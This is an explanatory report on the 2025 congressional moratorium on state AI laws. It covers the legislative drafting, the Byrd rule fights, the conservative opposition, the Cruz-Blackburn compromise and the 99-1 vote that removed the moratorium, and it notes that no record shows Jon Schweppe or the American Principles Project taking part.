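# Jon Schweppe, the American Principles Project and the defeat of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

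## What the moratorium on state AI laws would have done

Jon Schweppe was for years the policy director of the American Principles Project (APP), a socially conservative advocacy group led by Terry Schilling. He worked at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and antitrust agency, from March 2025 until he returned to APP in February 2026, so he was a federal official throughout the fight over the moratorium.

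The moratorium was a provision in the 2025 budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that would have stopped US states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. The House passed it in May, Senate Republicans rewrote it in June, and the Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025) cites a count of nearly 600 draft AI bills in 45 states that year.

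### Where the idea came from, and why it was in a budget bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, first proposed a pause on state AI regulation in May 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *US House committee advances 10-year moratorium on state AI regulation* (2025). He modeled it on the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which kept state and local governments from taxing internet access while the industry was young. On April 3, 2025, he submitted the idea to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in comments addressed to its chairman, Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican. *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025) called the pause a "learning period moratorium," a name that stuck for a while.

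Five weeks later Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, asked a panel of AI executives whether they would support "a 10-year learning period" on state regulation. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he was not sure what that meant but that a single light-touch federal approach sounded great. Within days Guthrie's committee published a draft containing a ten-year moratorium. The R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back* records that Thierer praised the draft but said he had written none of it.

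Guthrie carried the measure in the House, where his committee approved it on May 14 in a 30–24 party-line vote. Cruz carried it in the Senate.

The moratorium would have been a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Congress can do this under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause and often has, including for airlines and banks. But an ordinary bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and Republicans had only 53 seats. Reconciliation, a special procedure for budget bills, needs only a simple majority.

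That shortcut is subject to the Byrd rule, which keeps provisions unrelated to the budget out of a reconciliation bill. Any senator can object to a provision under the rule. The presiding officer then decides on the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, who at the time was Elizabeth MacDonough, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a guide by two supporters of the measure, named the two tests the moratorium was most likely to fail. A provision is out of order if it has no effect on federal spending or revenue, or if its budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to some other purpose. Much of the drafting in June was an attempt to pass these tests.

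### The House text

The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. Section 43201 gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems with commercial AI, and its subsection (c) contained the moratorium. The Transparency Coalition, a group that supports AI regulation, reproduces the wording in its *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). The moratorium would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. States could still have passed AI laws, but they could not have enforced those or the ones they already had.

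The definitions were broad. Any hardware, tool or data system counted as an AI system if any part of its operation used AI. An automated decision system was any computer process that used AI, machine learning, data analytics or statistical modeling to reduce a case to a simple output, such as a score or recommendation, that replaced or materially influenced a human decision. Statistical modeling is much older than what most people now call AI. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, warned that the same definition in the later Senate text could block state oversight of insurance algorithms and of the models behind utility rates. Frazier and Thierer, who supported the moratorium, also called the definitions broad.

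The moratorium was broad, but it had exceptions. States could still enforce laws whose primary purpose and effect was to help companies deploy AI, and they could charge reasonable fees. The most important exception was for generally applicable laws, meaning laws that cover AI and other things alike. A state could hold an AI system to such a law if it treated non-AI systems with "comparable functions" the same way. Shortly before the floor vote, House Republicans added an exception for any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty. A committee spokesperson told the IAPP that the change would protect enforcement of laws against child sexual abuse material (*Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*).

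Two invented state laws show how this would have worked. The first requires companies that offer companion chatbots to check users' ages and build in safeguards for minors, or face civil fines. The second is an ordinary fraud statute that forbids anyone to deceive a customer for money, also with civil fines.

The ban would have applied to the chatbot law, since a chatbot is an AI system and the law restricts it. The exceptions would not have exempted the law, because its purpose is not to speed up the use of AI and it imposes design requirements and liability on chatbots in particular. The legislature could have exempted it by making violations a crime. It could also have tried rewriting the law to cover every online service that converses with children, whatever the technology, the kind of redrafting Frazier and Thierer recommended to states. That might not have worked, because a court would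 have had to decide which services were "comparable" to a companion chatbot, and it isn't obvious that any are.

The example resembled a real dispute. At a House hearing the day before the vote, members repeatedly brought up a 14-year-old Florida boy who had died by suicide after interacting with a Character.AI chatbot. A federal judge had let a lawsuit against the company go forward. Such suits generally rest on general law, which supporters said the moratorium would leave alone. That assurance did not extend to a state rule requiring safeguards before anyone was harmed.

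The fraud statute looks much safer. It names no technology, and a state would use it against a company that cheats people through a chatbot just as it would against one that does so by telephone. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who defended the moratorium at that hearing, said that where consumer protection laws do not target AI specifically, "the states will be free to do that."

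That was clearly the intention, but the drafting left some doubt. The House had joined the main exceptions with the word "and". Frazier and Thierer treated each exception as enough on its own. On a strict reading, though, a law had to meet all of them, and no fraud statute has the primary purpose of helping companies deploy AI. The statute would then survive only if applying it to a chatbot did not count as "regulating" AI, and the bill did not define that word. Courts often presume that Congress does not mean to displace a state's traditional powers unless it says so clearly, and Frazier and Thierer thought this might lead judges to a narrower reading. They also noted that lawyers dispute whether the presumption applies when a statute expressly preempts state law. A judge would probably have let the fraud case proceed, but the state would still have had to spend time and money answering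 the company's argument.

### The switch to broadband money

Few people expected the House text to survive the Byrd rule. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, thought it "strains credulity" to call ten years of nationwide preemption a necessary condition of a computer upgrade at the Commerce Department. On June 5 Cruz's committee released a different version, which tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal program created in 2021 to pay for high-speed internet where people lack it. Cruz proposed to add $500 million to BEAD for AI infrastructure and to deny BEAD money to states that did not comply with the moratorium. Inside Global Tech's *Senate parliamentarian clears revised state AI enforcement moratorium for reconciliation bill* (2025) explained that linking the moratorium to federal spending made a favorable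 ruling from the parliamentarian more likely.

The exceptions changed too, as Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) shows. The committee dropped the test of "comparable functions" and exempted requirements under "a generally applicable law, such as a body of common law". That was better for the fraud statute, although the troublesome "and" remained. The committee also removed the exception for criminal penalties, which had been the simplest way for a state to save its chatbot law.

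It was unclear whether the June 5 version was a funding condition. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, pointed out in *The Senate's AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients* (2025) that the moratorium clause did not mention money. It barred every "eligible entity" from enforcing AI laws, and under the BEAD statute that term effectively covers every state. Other clauses withheld or took back funds from states that disobeyed, but on this reading a state could not escape the ban by turning the money down. The committee's next draft limited the ban to states that received BEAD money after the bill became law, which suggests that the problem was real.

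MacDonough cleared a revised version over the weekend of June 21. It renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", kept its ten-year length, and set aside $25 million of the new money for bulk purchasing agreements for AI infrastructure. Axios' *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025) reported that this set-aside had helped the provision get cleared, and that parts of the section were now officially estimated to have a small effect on the budget.

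### $500 million or $42 billion

The dispute then turned to how much money a state would risk by regulating AI. Cruz said it would risk only its share of the new $500 million. *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, a one-page summary from the Senate Commerce Committee's Republican majority, called the pause voluntary and said the conditions would bind a state "if - and only if" it chose to take some of the new money.

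In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Cantwell argued that the moratorium put all of a state's BEAD money at risk, not just its share of the new $500 million, which was about 1.2% of the program. Her example was Utah, which had been assigned $317 million in BEAD money and had a law requiring businesses to disclose when a customer is dealing with generative AI. Utah had not yet passed the money on to the companies that would lay the cables. The draft barred the government from committing funds under "this section", a phrase that covers the whole BEAD statute, for spending by any state or subcontractor out of compliance. Cantwell argued that Utah would therefore have to certify that it was not enforcing its AI law before it could build anything, even if it never applied for the new money.

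Bullock and Arnold (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, took a position between the senators' in *The AI Moratorium*. They agreed with Cruz that the funding bar applied only to new money. But a separate clause let the Commerce Department take back funds from any state that broke the moratorium, without limiting which funds. A state that accepted a small part of the $500 million and later broke the terms, even by accident, could lose its entire broadband grant. A state that refused the new money was safer, but if the department took back its old grant for another reason, such as wasteful spending, the state would have to accept the moratorium to get the grant again.

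This reading seems the most convincing, and Cruz's own office came close to conceding the main point. On June 30 it said that states could lose existing BEAD funds only if they took the extra money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). Taking it was voluntary, but a state that did so risked much more than its share of $500 million. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs BEAD, also weakened Cruz's case. He had posted that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI" and end "the chaos of 50 different state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025). An optional grant program could hardly do that unless nearly every state felt obliged to join.

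The parliamentarian, MacDonough, also reconsidered. She met Cruz and Cantwell on the night of June 25, and the next day Cantwell told reporters that MacDonough wanted the provision rewritten. The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in 'big, beautiful bill'* reported that Cruz's office would not discuss the conversation and accused Democrats of trying to "wishcast in public". MacDonough gave her final advice on June 27. According to Senate Democrats' announcement, she advised that the provision complied with the Byrd rule as long as its conditions applied only to the new $500 million. Cruz declared the issue settled.

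Republicans released new text the same day. In a July 1 update to *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), the Center for American Progress judged that the new text fixed nearly every problem it had raised about the older broadband money. But the lawyers Arnold and Bullock (2025) maintained in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that their objections still applied to the text as it stood on the afternoon of June 30.

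One of those objections concerned the legal right that the moratorium would probably have given private companies. The moratorium was worded as a prohibition, and courts had allowed private companies to sue under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act. If a state had taken the new money and then fined a chatbot company under its law on minors, the company could probably have used the moratorium as a defense and had the case thrown out. The state could not simply have enforced its law and accepted the loss of the grant. Arnold and Bullock argued that giving such a right to companies that were not parties to the grant could not be a necessary condition of federal spending. As far as they could tell, MacDonough had not ruled on the point.

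The Senate parliamentarian's approval meant that the moratorium could pass with a simple majority, but a senator could still move to strike it. Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reported that four Republican votes would be enough to remove the provision if every Democrat voted to do so. Three Republicans had already said they opposed it: Josh Hawley of Missouri, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee.

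## The conservative case against the moratorium, and where Schweppe and APP stood

Many others on the right opposed the moratorium along with Hawley, Johnson and Blackburn. In June the House Freedom Caucus, a bloc of hard-line Republicans, sent the Senate a memo asking it to drop the moratorium, according to *Conservative Opposition to AI Moratorium Emerges, CA Advances Chatbot Bill*, a newsletter from The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia called the provision a "poison pill" and said she would vote against the whole bill if it came back to the House with the moratorium still in it. Her threat was serious because the House had passed the bill by one vote.

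No statement, letter or advertisement has surfaced that shows APP or Schweppe taking part in the fight between May and July 2025, although APP seemed a natural ally of the moratorium's conservative opponents. APP had spent years attacking large technology companies' legal protections, and Schweppe had co-written its main proposal on the subject.

### Schweppe's career up to 2025

Schweppe graduated from Augustana College in 2010, worked on several political campaigns and joined APP in late 2014. As its policy director, he promoted the group's legislative priorities to federal and state lawmakers. His APP staff biography, *Jon Schweppe*, names one piece of his work, a 2020 report on Section 230.

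Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. In *Protecting Free Speech and Defending Kids* (2020), the civil liberties lawyer Craig Parshall and Schweppe described it as half of a broken bargain. Congress had offered platforms an immunity that no other industry had, and in return it expected them to keep indecent material away from children. The Supreme Court then struck down much of the rest of the act, which left the immunity without the obligations. Parshall and Schweppe argued that the companies had since used their freedom to take down conservative speech while leaving pornography easily accessible to minors.

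They wanted to keep Section 230 but make companies earn its protection, with different conditions for the largest platforms and for everyone else. A "market-dominant" platform would lose its immunity unless its moderation was reasonably consistent with the First Amendment, as if the platform were a government body. Users could sue such a platform for damages if it removed or buried a post that the government could not lawfully have censored. The FTC would review whether a company was dominant and whether its policies met the standard, and the Justice Department would certify the result, though a court could still disagree.

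The conditions on children applied to platforms of every size. A company would lose its immunity if it knowingly allowed the distribution of obscene or harmful material without an effective system for screening out users under 18, or if it knowingly permitted illicit contact between an adult and a child. Parshall and Schweppe called this a small-government approach because it relied on the threat of private lawsuits to change companies' behavior. In American Principles Project's *APP Releases Blueprint to Amend Sec. 230, Combat Big Tech Censorship* (2020), Schweppe said Section 230 "does not function as it should today". APP later promoted a bill in Congress that it said closely followed the blueprint.

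Someone with these views would probably have disliked a measure that freed AI companies from state rules without requiring anything from them in return. But the report is weak evidence of what Schweppe thought of the moratorium, because all of its remedies were federal and it did not discuss whether states should write their own rules for technology companies. A person could agree with all of it and still prefer a single national law on AI, if that law was strict enough.

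On March 9, 2025, Schweppe announced on social media that FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson had hired him as a senior policy adviser, as MLex's *US FTC's Ferguson hires two new advisors* (2025) reported. ProPublica's *Jonathan Schweppe*, which reproduces his financial disclosure, lists March 2025 as the end of his time as APP's policy director but also records an agreement to take unpaid leave from APP while he worked for the government.

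### What Schweppe and APP did during the fight

Schweppe is not known to have commented publicly on the moratorium during those three months, either as an FTC official or as a private citizen. The American Conservative's *Jon Schweppe* (2022), the magazine's running list of his articles, has no entries between July 31, 2024, and June 20, 2026. He may have commented on his X account, in his Substack newsletter, or in private.

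Federal law would not have required Schweppe to stay completely silent. The Anti-Lobbying Act forbids officials to use money appropriated by Congress to press its members for or against a bill, except through official channels. Another statute protects federal employees' right to petition Congress. Schweppe could probably have given a personal opinion on his own time, but the commerce secretary was promoting the moratorium, and as an adviser at another agency, Schweppe may have seen good reason to stay out of it.

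APP itself was under no such constraint, but no statement on the moratorium has surfaced from Terry Schilling, its president, or from Paul Dupont, who handled its press inquiries in 2020. Nor has any evidence surfaced of advertising, contacts with senators, or a reaction to the Cruz-Blackburn compromise or the final vote. This does not prove that APP did nothing, since it could have published something on its own website that no one else picked up, or lobbied senators quietly.

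The coalition letters are firmer evidence, because they list who signed. Faith leaders in the coalition Logos & Sofia (2025), among them the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, wrote to congressional leaders on June 23. They called it "coercion" to make broadband money depend on a state not regulating AI. APP did not sign that letter or Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), sent to the Senate two days later. Its absence from the second letter is unsurprising, since most of the signatories were unions, civil rights groups and progressive organizations such as Greenpeace.

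The letters on child safety are better evidence of where APP stood. Large coalitions wrote to the Senate on June 27 and June 30, and this time the signatories included several groups politically close to APP: the Center for Arizona Policy, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life. APP signed neither letter. Groups stay off coalition letters for many reasons, including dislike of the other signatories, so APP's absence does not mean that it supported the moratorium.

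APP signed a different letter that spring, which was unrelated to the moratorium. The Tech Oversight Project's newsletter listed APP among the conservative groups asking Attorney General Pam Bondi to investigate whether Apple had lied in court during its case against Epic Games. The letter is easy to mistake for evidence of APP's position on the moratorium because the same newsletter opened with news of conservative opposition to it.

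### States' rights and the California problem

The conservatives who spoke up most often appealed to federalism. In an interview quoted by The Tech Oversight Project, Ron Johnson said Congress should not set a federal standard yet and added, "Let the states experiment." On June 27, 17 Republican governors, including Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Spencer Cox of Utah, asked congressional leaders to strip the moratorium from a bill they otherwise supported. They had particular laws to defend, including Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's AI disclosure law, which Cantwell had used as her example. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already signed a letter against the House text.

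Supporters answered that AI is interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. Grover Norquist's group, Americans for Tax Reform, argued that companies could not comply with 50 different sets of rules, even if none of the rules was outrageous. The group pointed to thousands of proposals in state legislatures, but companies have to comply only with those that become law.

Erwin made the better reply in *The Senate misses its moment on AI*, written after the vote, which argued that conservatives had misunderstood their choice. The biggest AI developers are based in California, so if Congress does nothing, California's rules for them become the rules for everyone. A vote against the moratorium was therefore a vote "to empower Sacramento at the expense of Nashville". Erwin's example was a California bill that would have made developers liable for harmful uses of their models.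 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but Erwin did not think conservatives should have to rely on Newsom's judgment. He noted that Republicans had accepted the same reasoning about cars when they voted to overturn California's permission to set stricter emissions rules.

This is a strong argument, and some opponents accepted part of it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, attacked the moratorium in a Fox News opinion piece the day after Cruz's committee released the text. But Heritage also complained that California and Colorado were imposing "European-style" regulation that hurt small companies and developers of open-source models. It proposed that Congress block only laws of that kind.

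The Senate version would have done little to restrain California, which weakens Erwin's argument. Michael Toscano and Jared Hayden of the Institute for Family Studies, writing in Compact, took up a point that Heritage scholars had made about the broadband money. Poorer Republican states depended on it and would have had to give up their AI laws to get more, while California and New York had budgets large enough to refuse and go on regulating. Erwin's argument fits the House text much better, since that text would have bound California regardless, but by late June senators were no longer voting on it.

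### Children, and what existing law could do

Social conservatives cared about protecting children at least as much as they cared about federalism. Tutor (2025) argued in *Keeping States From Governing AI Helps Big Tech and Harms Kids* that the moratorium would paralyze the country's most urgent online reforms, including state laws against deepfake child sexual abuse material.

Heritage's version of the argument covered social media as well as chatbots. At least 12 states had passed laws requiring parental consent or age checks before minors could use social media. These laws do not mention AI, but the moratorium also covered "automated decision systems", and Heritage thought this phrase could describe the software that chooses what appears in a TikTok or Instagram feed. Because the state laws single out social media, a company could have argued that they were not generally applicable and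 that the moratorium blocked them. A court might have rejected that argument, but the laws at risk were the kind that APP had wanted Congress to encourage, since Parshall and Schweppe had asked for age checks in 2020.

In written testimony to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Thierer of the R Street Institute replied that the moratorium would not leave people unprotected. He listed existing laws that cover harm done by AI, including those on deceptive business practices, civil rights and defective products. The list is accurate, and it counters the Demand Progress letter's claim that AI companies would have enjoyed total immunity. But most of those laws help only after someone has been harmed.

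### Distrust of the technology companies

Many conservatives did not believe that the companies deserved the benefit of the doubt. The Institute for Family Studies' *Republicans Must Say No to the AI Regulation Moratorium*, published on June 17, 2025, said that voters angry about what smartphones and social media had done to children had helped return Donald Trump to office. It said Republicans were now falling back into "old libertarian habits". The lawyer Mike Davis told Steve Bannon's program that the moratorium would let AI companies ignore Florida and Texas laws against the censorship of conservatives.

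Keith Rothfus, a former Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, called the moratorium "Section 230 immunity on steroids" in his American Spectator article *The Big Beautiful Bill's Moratorium on AI Regulation Is Dangerous*. The legal comparison is loose, because Section 230 blocks many lawsuits against platforms even under ordinary state law, while Congress meant the moratorium to leave ordinary state law in place. The politics were similar, though, because Congress would again have protected a young industry before anyone knew what it would do, and conservatives who regretted Section 230 did not want to repeat that decision.

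Supporters replied that regulation often helps large companies, because they can afford the lawyers and their smaller rivals cannot. Cruz's staff deliberately included small firms in the Senate Commerce Committee's collection of endorsements, *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. Heritage's complaint about California and Colorado shows that opponents took this argument seriously too. But the argument applies to burdensome laws, and the moratorium would also have stopped states from enforcing laws that were simple and cheap to comply with, such as Utah's disclosure rule.

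### Waiting for Congress, and racing China

Even conservatives who wanted a national standard doubted that Congress would write one. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's Republican attorney general, said in an interview reported by The Washington Stand that "technology moves fast and Congress moves slow." He expected a ten-year moratorium to leave a vacuum that a few giant companies would fill. Rothfus, who had served three terms in the House, agreed that a national framework was the right way to resolve conflicting state laws but called it "wholly unrealistic" to expect one from such a divided Congress.

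Supporters had no very good answer to this. Norquist said that AI regulation must come from the federal government, but the moratorium contained no federal rules and no deadline for writing any. Thierer argued that the pause itself was useful because it would give the market time to grow. Americans for Tax Reform cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act as a successful precedent. That law also began as a temporary measure, and Congress kept extending it until making the ban permanent in 2016, so anyone worried that a pause on AI laws would outlast its ten years could have cited it too.

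The remaining argument was competition with China, which supporters raised constantly. Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, a group aligned with the technology industry, told The Texas Tribune (2025) that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". The Republican governors also wanted to win that competition, but would not sacrifice their residents' health and safety to do so. Neither side offered much evidence of how much state laws slow AI development. Supporters themselves said that the United States was ahead, and it had taken that lead while states were free to regulate. That doesn't show the state laws were harmless, because many were new and the stricter ones might have slowed development later.

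### The Institute for Family Studies poll

The Institute for Family Studies also commissioned a poll from YouGov. Toscano and Hayden reported in Compact that 55% of respondents opposed the moratorium and 18% supported it. Among people aged 18 to 34, 70% opposed it and 10% supported it. The institute said that Trump voters opposed the measure by more than 20 percentage points, a result that opponents were keen to show Republican senators.

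The poll calls for some caution because the institute was campaigning against the moratorium when it published the numbers, and the Compact article gave neither the sample size nor the wording of the question. The article also described the respondents as "voting Americans" in one sentence and as "Americans" in the next. Wording matters a great deal when a poll asks about an obscure provision. People may respond differently to a ban on state protections for children than to a pause on conflicting state rules, and people in Washington were describing the moratorium in both ways. About 27% of the respondents neither supported nor opposed it. Still, a gap of 37 points is large, and only a very slanted question would produce it if the public actually favored the measure.

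## The Cruz-Blackburn compromise and the 99-1 vote

By the last weekend of June, Republican senators Hawley, Johnson, Blackburn and Rand Paul of Kentucky opposed the moratorium, and four Republican votes were enough to remove it. Cruz needed to win back at least one of the four senators. Blackburn had specific objections that he could bargain over. She wanted to protect state laws on children's online safety and on the rights of recording artists, who matter a great deal in Tennessee.

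### What the compromise said

The Congressional Record (2025) prints the compromise in full as amendment 2602. The amendment cut the moratorium from ten years to five, counted from the day the bill became law, so a state that accepted the new broadband money in 2028 would have had to comply for only about two years. As before, the moratorium applied only to states that took a share of that $500 million, and a state that then broke the terms could still lose its older BEAD grant.

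The main change was that the exception for generally applicable laws now listed examples of such laws, including those on deceptive business practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. The amendment also avoided the problem with the word "and" in the House text, because a law had to fit only one of the two main exceptions and also meet a condition on fees.

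The problem was a condition that followed the list. An exempt law had to be one that could address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" while reasonably carrying out its broader purposes. The amendment did not define an undue burden or specify what a burden had to be disproportionate to.

### Testing it on the ELVIS Act

Tennessee's ELVIS Act was the law Blackburn most obviously wanted to save. The state passed it in March 2024. According to PYMNTS, it added AI-specific protections to an older law on the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. The new protections included a ban on AI-generated imitations of a performer's voice.

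Suppose Tennessee had taken some of the new money and then tried to enforce the act against a company whose software copied a country singer's voice. The company could have argued that the act's AI provisions were not generally applicable, since the amendment mentioned publicity laws only as examples of generally applicable laws. It could also have argued that the act put a disproportionate burden on AI.

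Bullock and Arnold thought the argument about burden would probably succeed. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI systems and what they produce, so AI companies bear nearly all of its effects. The two lawyers rejected a reading that would have spared the act, in which the condition applied only to common law, the last item on the list. They did so partly because a comma separated the condition from the whole list, and partly because common law is so general that it was the item least likely to burden AI disproportionately.

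Tennessee could reasonably have replied that "disproportionate" could mean out of proportion to the law's purpose, and that a ban on copying singers' voices is not an excessive way to prevent that copying. A judge might have agreed, but the state might still have had to go to court to secure the exemption Blackburn would have obtained.

### The argument over the text

The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the wording, arguing that the list only clarified that the moratorium already spared generally applicable laws. It dismissed the idea of a big loophole for companies and predicted instead that states would find creative ways to regulate AI under the heading of general law. It conceded that enforcing the pause raised hard questions.

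This defense is fair for ordinary fraud statutes, but it doesn't help the ELVIS Act. If the list only restated the old exception, a law written with AI in mind was no safer than before, and Blackburn had gained only the shorter time limit.

Opponents said the condition undid the exemptions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) argued that many laws against AI-driven harms burden AI disproportionately "by necessity", citing the ELVIS Act as an example. Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'* (2025) called the exemptions "meaningless" and said the condition would undermine every state consumer protection law. That was an exaggeration, because a general fraud law rarely burdens AI more than anything else, but EPIC's narrower point is much harder to answer.

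Cantwell listed many threatened laws in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*. Her best examples were measures aimed at chatbots, such as a New York proposal to make companies provide suicide hotline information when self-harm came up. She also warned that Meta and TikTok would use the condition against pending lawsuits over addictive design, by calling any limit on their recommendation algorithms an undue burden. Her robocall example was weaker. Arkansas has restricted automatic dialing since 1981, but the amendment defined an automated decision system as one that issues something like a score or recommendation, which an old dialing machine does not do.

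Cantwell said that states and parents would have to prove that a law met the condition, as did a coalition of more than 130 organizations quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The amendment did not say who had to prove this, although a state that took the money would have had to certify its compliance.

Cantwell and Cruz also continued their dispute about broadband. Cantwell argued that Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who had to approve each state's broadband plan, could withhold approval until the state accepted some of the new money. According to Communications Daily (2025), Cruz's office maintained that he had abandoned his original plan to put conditions on the whole program.

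### From the deal to the vote

Blackburn announced the deal on the night of Sunday, June 29. *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, cites a Politico report that she agreed partly because she thought the deal would help her Kids Online Safety Act, which she wanted Cruz to advance. Bullock and Arnold published their criticism of the text before 10 p.m. that night, and on Monday several advocacy groups passed the criticism on to Senate leaders.

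Tina Nguyen reconstructed that Monday for The Verge in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, largely from interviews with participants. She reports that Mike Davis, who runs the conservative legal group the Article III Project, called Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, at 8 a.m. Davis wanted the first hour of Bannon's daily program, *War Room*. Bannon had assumed that Blackburn's deal settled the matter, but Davis told him that the compromise was worse than the original.

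The two men and their guests spent hours on air attacking what they called "AI amnesty" and urging viewers to contact their senators. Davis later said 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts. Bannon also spoke to Blackburn by phone that morning. By his own account, he promised her his audience's support and told her not to think she had to compromise.

By 2 p.m. a lobbyist had heard that Blackburn would try to strike the provision. At about 6 p.m. Bannon announced that she had changed sides, while a Republican aide was still telling reporters that she had not. Two hours later Blackburn issued a statement that thanked Cruz for his efforts but said the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Axios, 2025).

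At about 9 p.m. Blackburn filed an amendment with Cantwell to remove the whole section. Cantwell had offered the same amendment earlier in the day with Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. Markey and Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, joined the new one, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025).

Nguyen counted the Senate as tied at 50–50 until Collins signed on. A tie would have saved the moratorium, since an amendment needs a majority. But that count included only three Republicans against the moratorium, Blackburn, Hawley and Paul. If Johnson voted in line with his statements, Blackburn's change of mind had already given opponents 51 votes, and Collins added a 52nd.

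Trump might still have rescued the provision. He had reportedly approved the compromise over the weekend, and its supporters hoped he would say so publicly and win back Republicans. Davis said he had told important people in the administration not to support it. A rumor spread that Trump would issue a statement at 1 a.m., but none came. Davis's calls may have been the reason. Trump may also have seen little point in defending a compromise that one of its two authors had abandoned, especially when he wanted the bill finished by July 4.

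The Senate reached the issue after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, July 1, during the vote-a-rama, the long series of amendment votes held before the Senate passes a reconciliation bill. Cruz called up the compromise and told senators that Trump had described it as "a terrific agreement". He blamed its collapse on "outside interests", including China, Gavin Newsom and the head of a teachers' union. In the Associated Press report *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Brown and O'Brien (2025) noted that he did not mention the Republican governors and attorneys general who had also opposed the moratorium.

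Cruz then withdrew the compromise and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of how anyone voted. Blackburn replied that Congress had repeatedly failed to pass laws on new technology while the states had succeeded, and she asked for a recorded vote. The amendment passed 99-1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it. Brown and O'Brien gave no reason for his vote, though they noted that he opposed the wider budget bill. He had also just announced his retirement.

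### Why Cruz voted to remove his own provision

Cruz did not explain his vote directly. He came closest when he said that many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". By then he had lost, and with the compromise withdrawn, the bill contained only the ten-year moratorium, which he had already agreed to soften. Voting to keep it would only have shown how few senators still supported him.

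Republicans also had a larger bill to pass. The Senate passed it later that day by 51 votes to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie (Congressional Record, *Daily Digest*, 2025). The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that removing the moratorium eliminated a major sticking point for some conservatives. Marjorie Taylor Greene had threatened to vote against the bill in the House, which gave Republicans another reason to drop the provision.

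The lopsided total is therefore weak evidence of how many senators objected to the moratorium itself. Cruz had defended it minutes before he voted to remove it. According to Nguyen, the compromise had seemed to have enough votes to pass on Monday morning. Cruz insisted on the floor that it would have passed easily. Most of the Republicans who voted against the moratorium changed sides only once the outcome was clear, though Nguyen took their votes as a demonstration of the populists' power.

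Some opponents of the moratorium did not oppose preemption itself. Blackburn said in her Monday night statement that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" such as the Kids Online Safety Act. Cantwell said after the vote that the Senate could now work on a federal framework for AI. The Transformer newsletter guessed that a moratorium limited to laws on extreme risks, like the California bill Newsom had vetoed, would have passed. This fits Blackburn's willingness to make a deal once she thought the laws she cared about were safe.

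### Who changed Blackburn's mind

The Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists who spoke to Nguyen attributed the reversal entirely to Bannon and Davis. Some evidence supports them. Bannon announced Blackburn's decision two hours before she did, so he was clearly in touch with her. But much of the story comes from the two men themselves. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, told Nguyen that events had gone basically as they described, then sent her a link to Bannon's own show. After the article appeared, Blackburn's spokesperson disputed that Bannon had persuaded her to drop the deal, but her office had an obvious interest in denying it, since few senators want to seem swayed by a talk show host.

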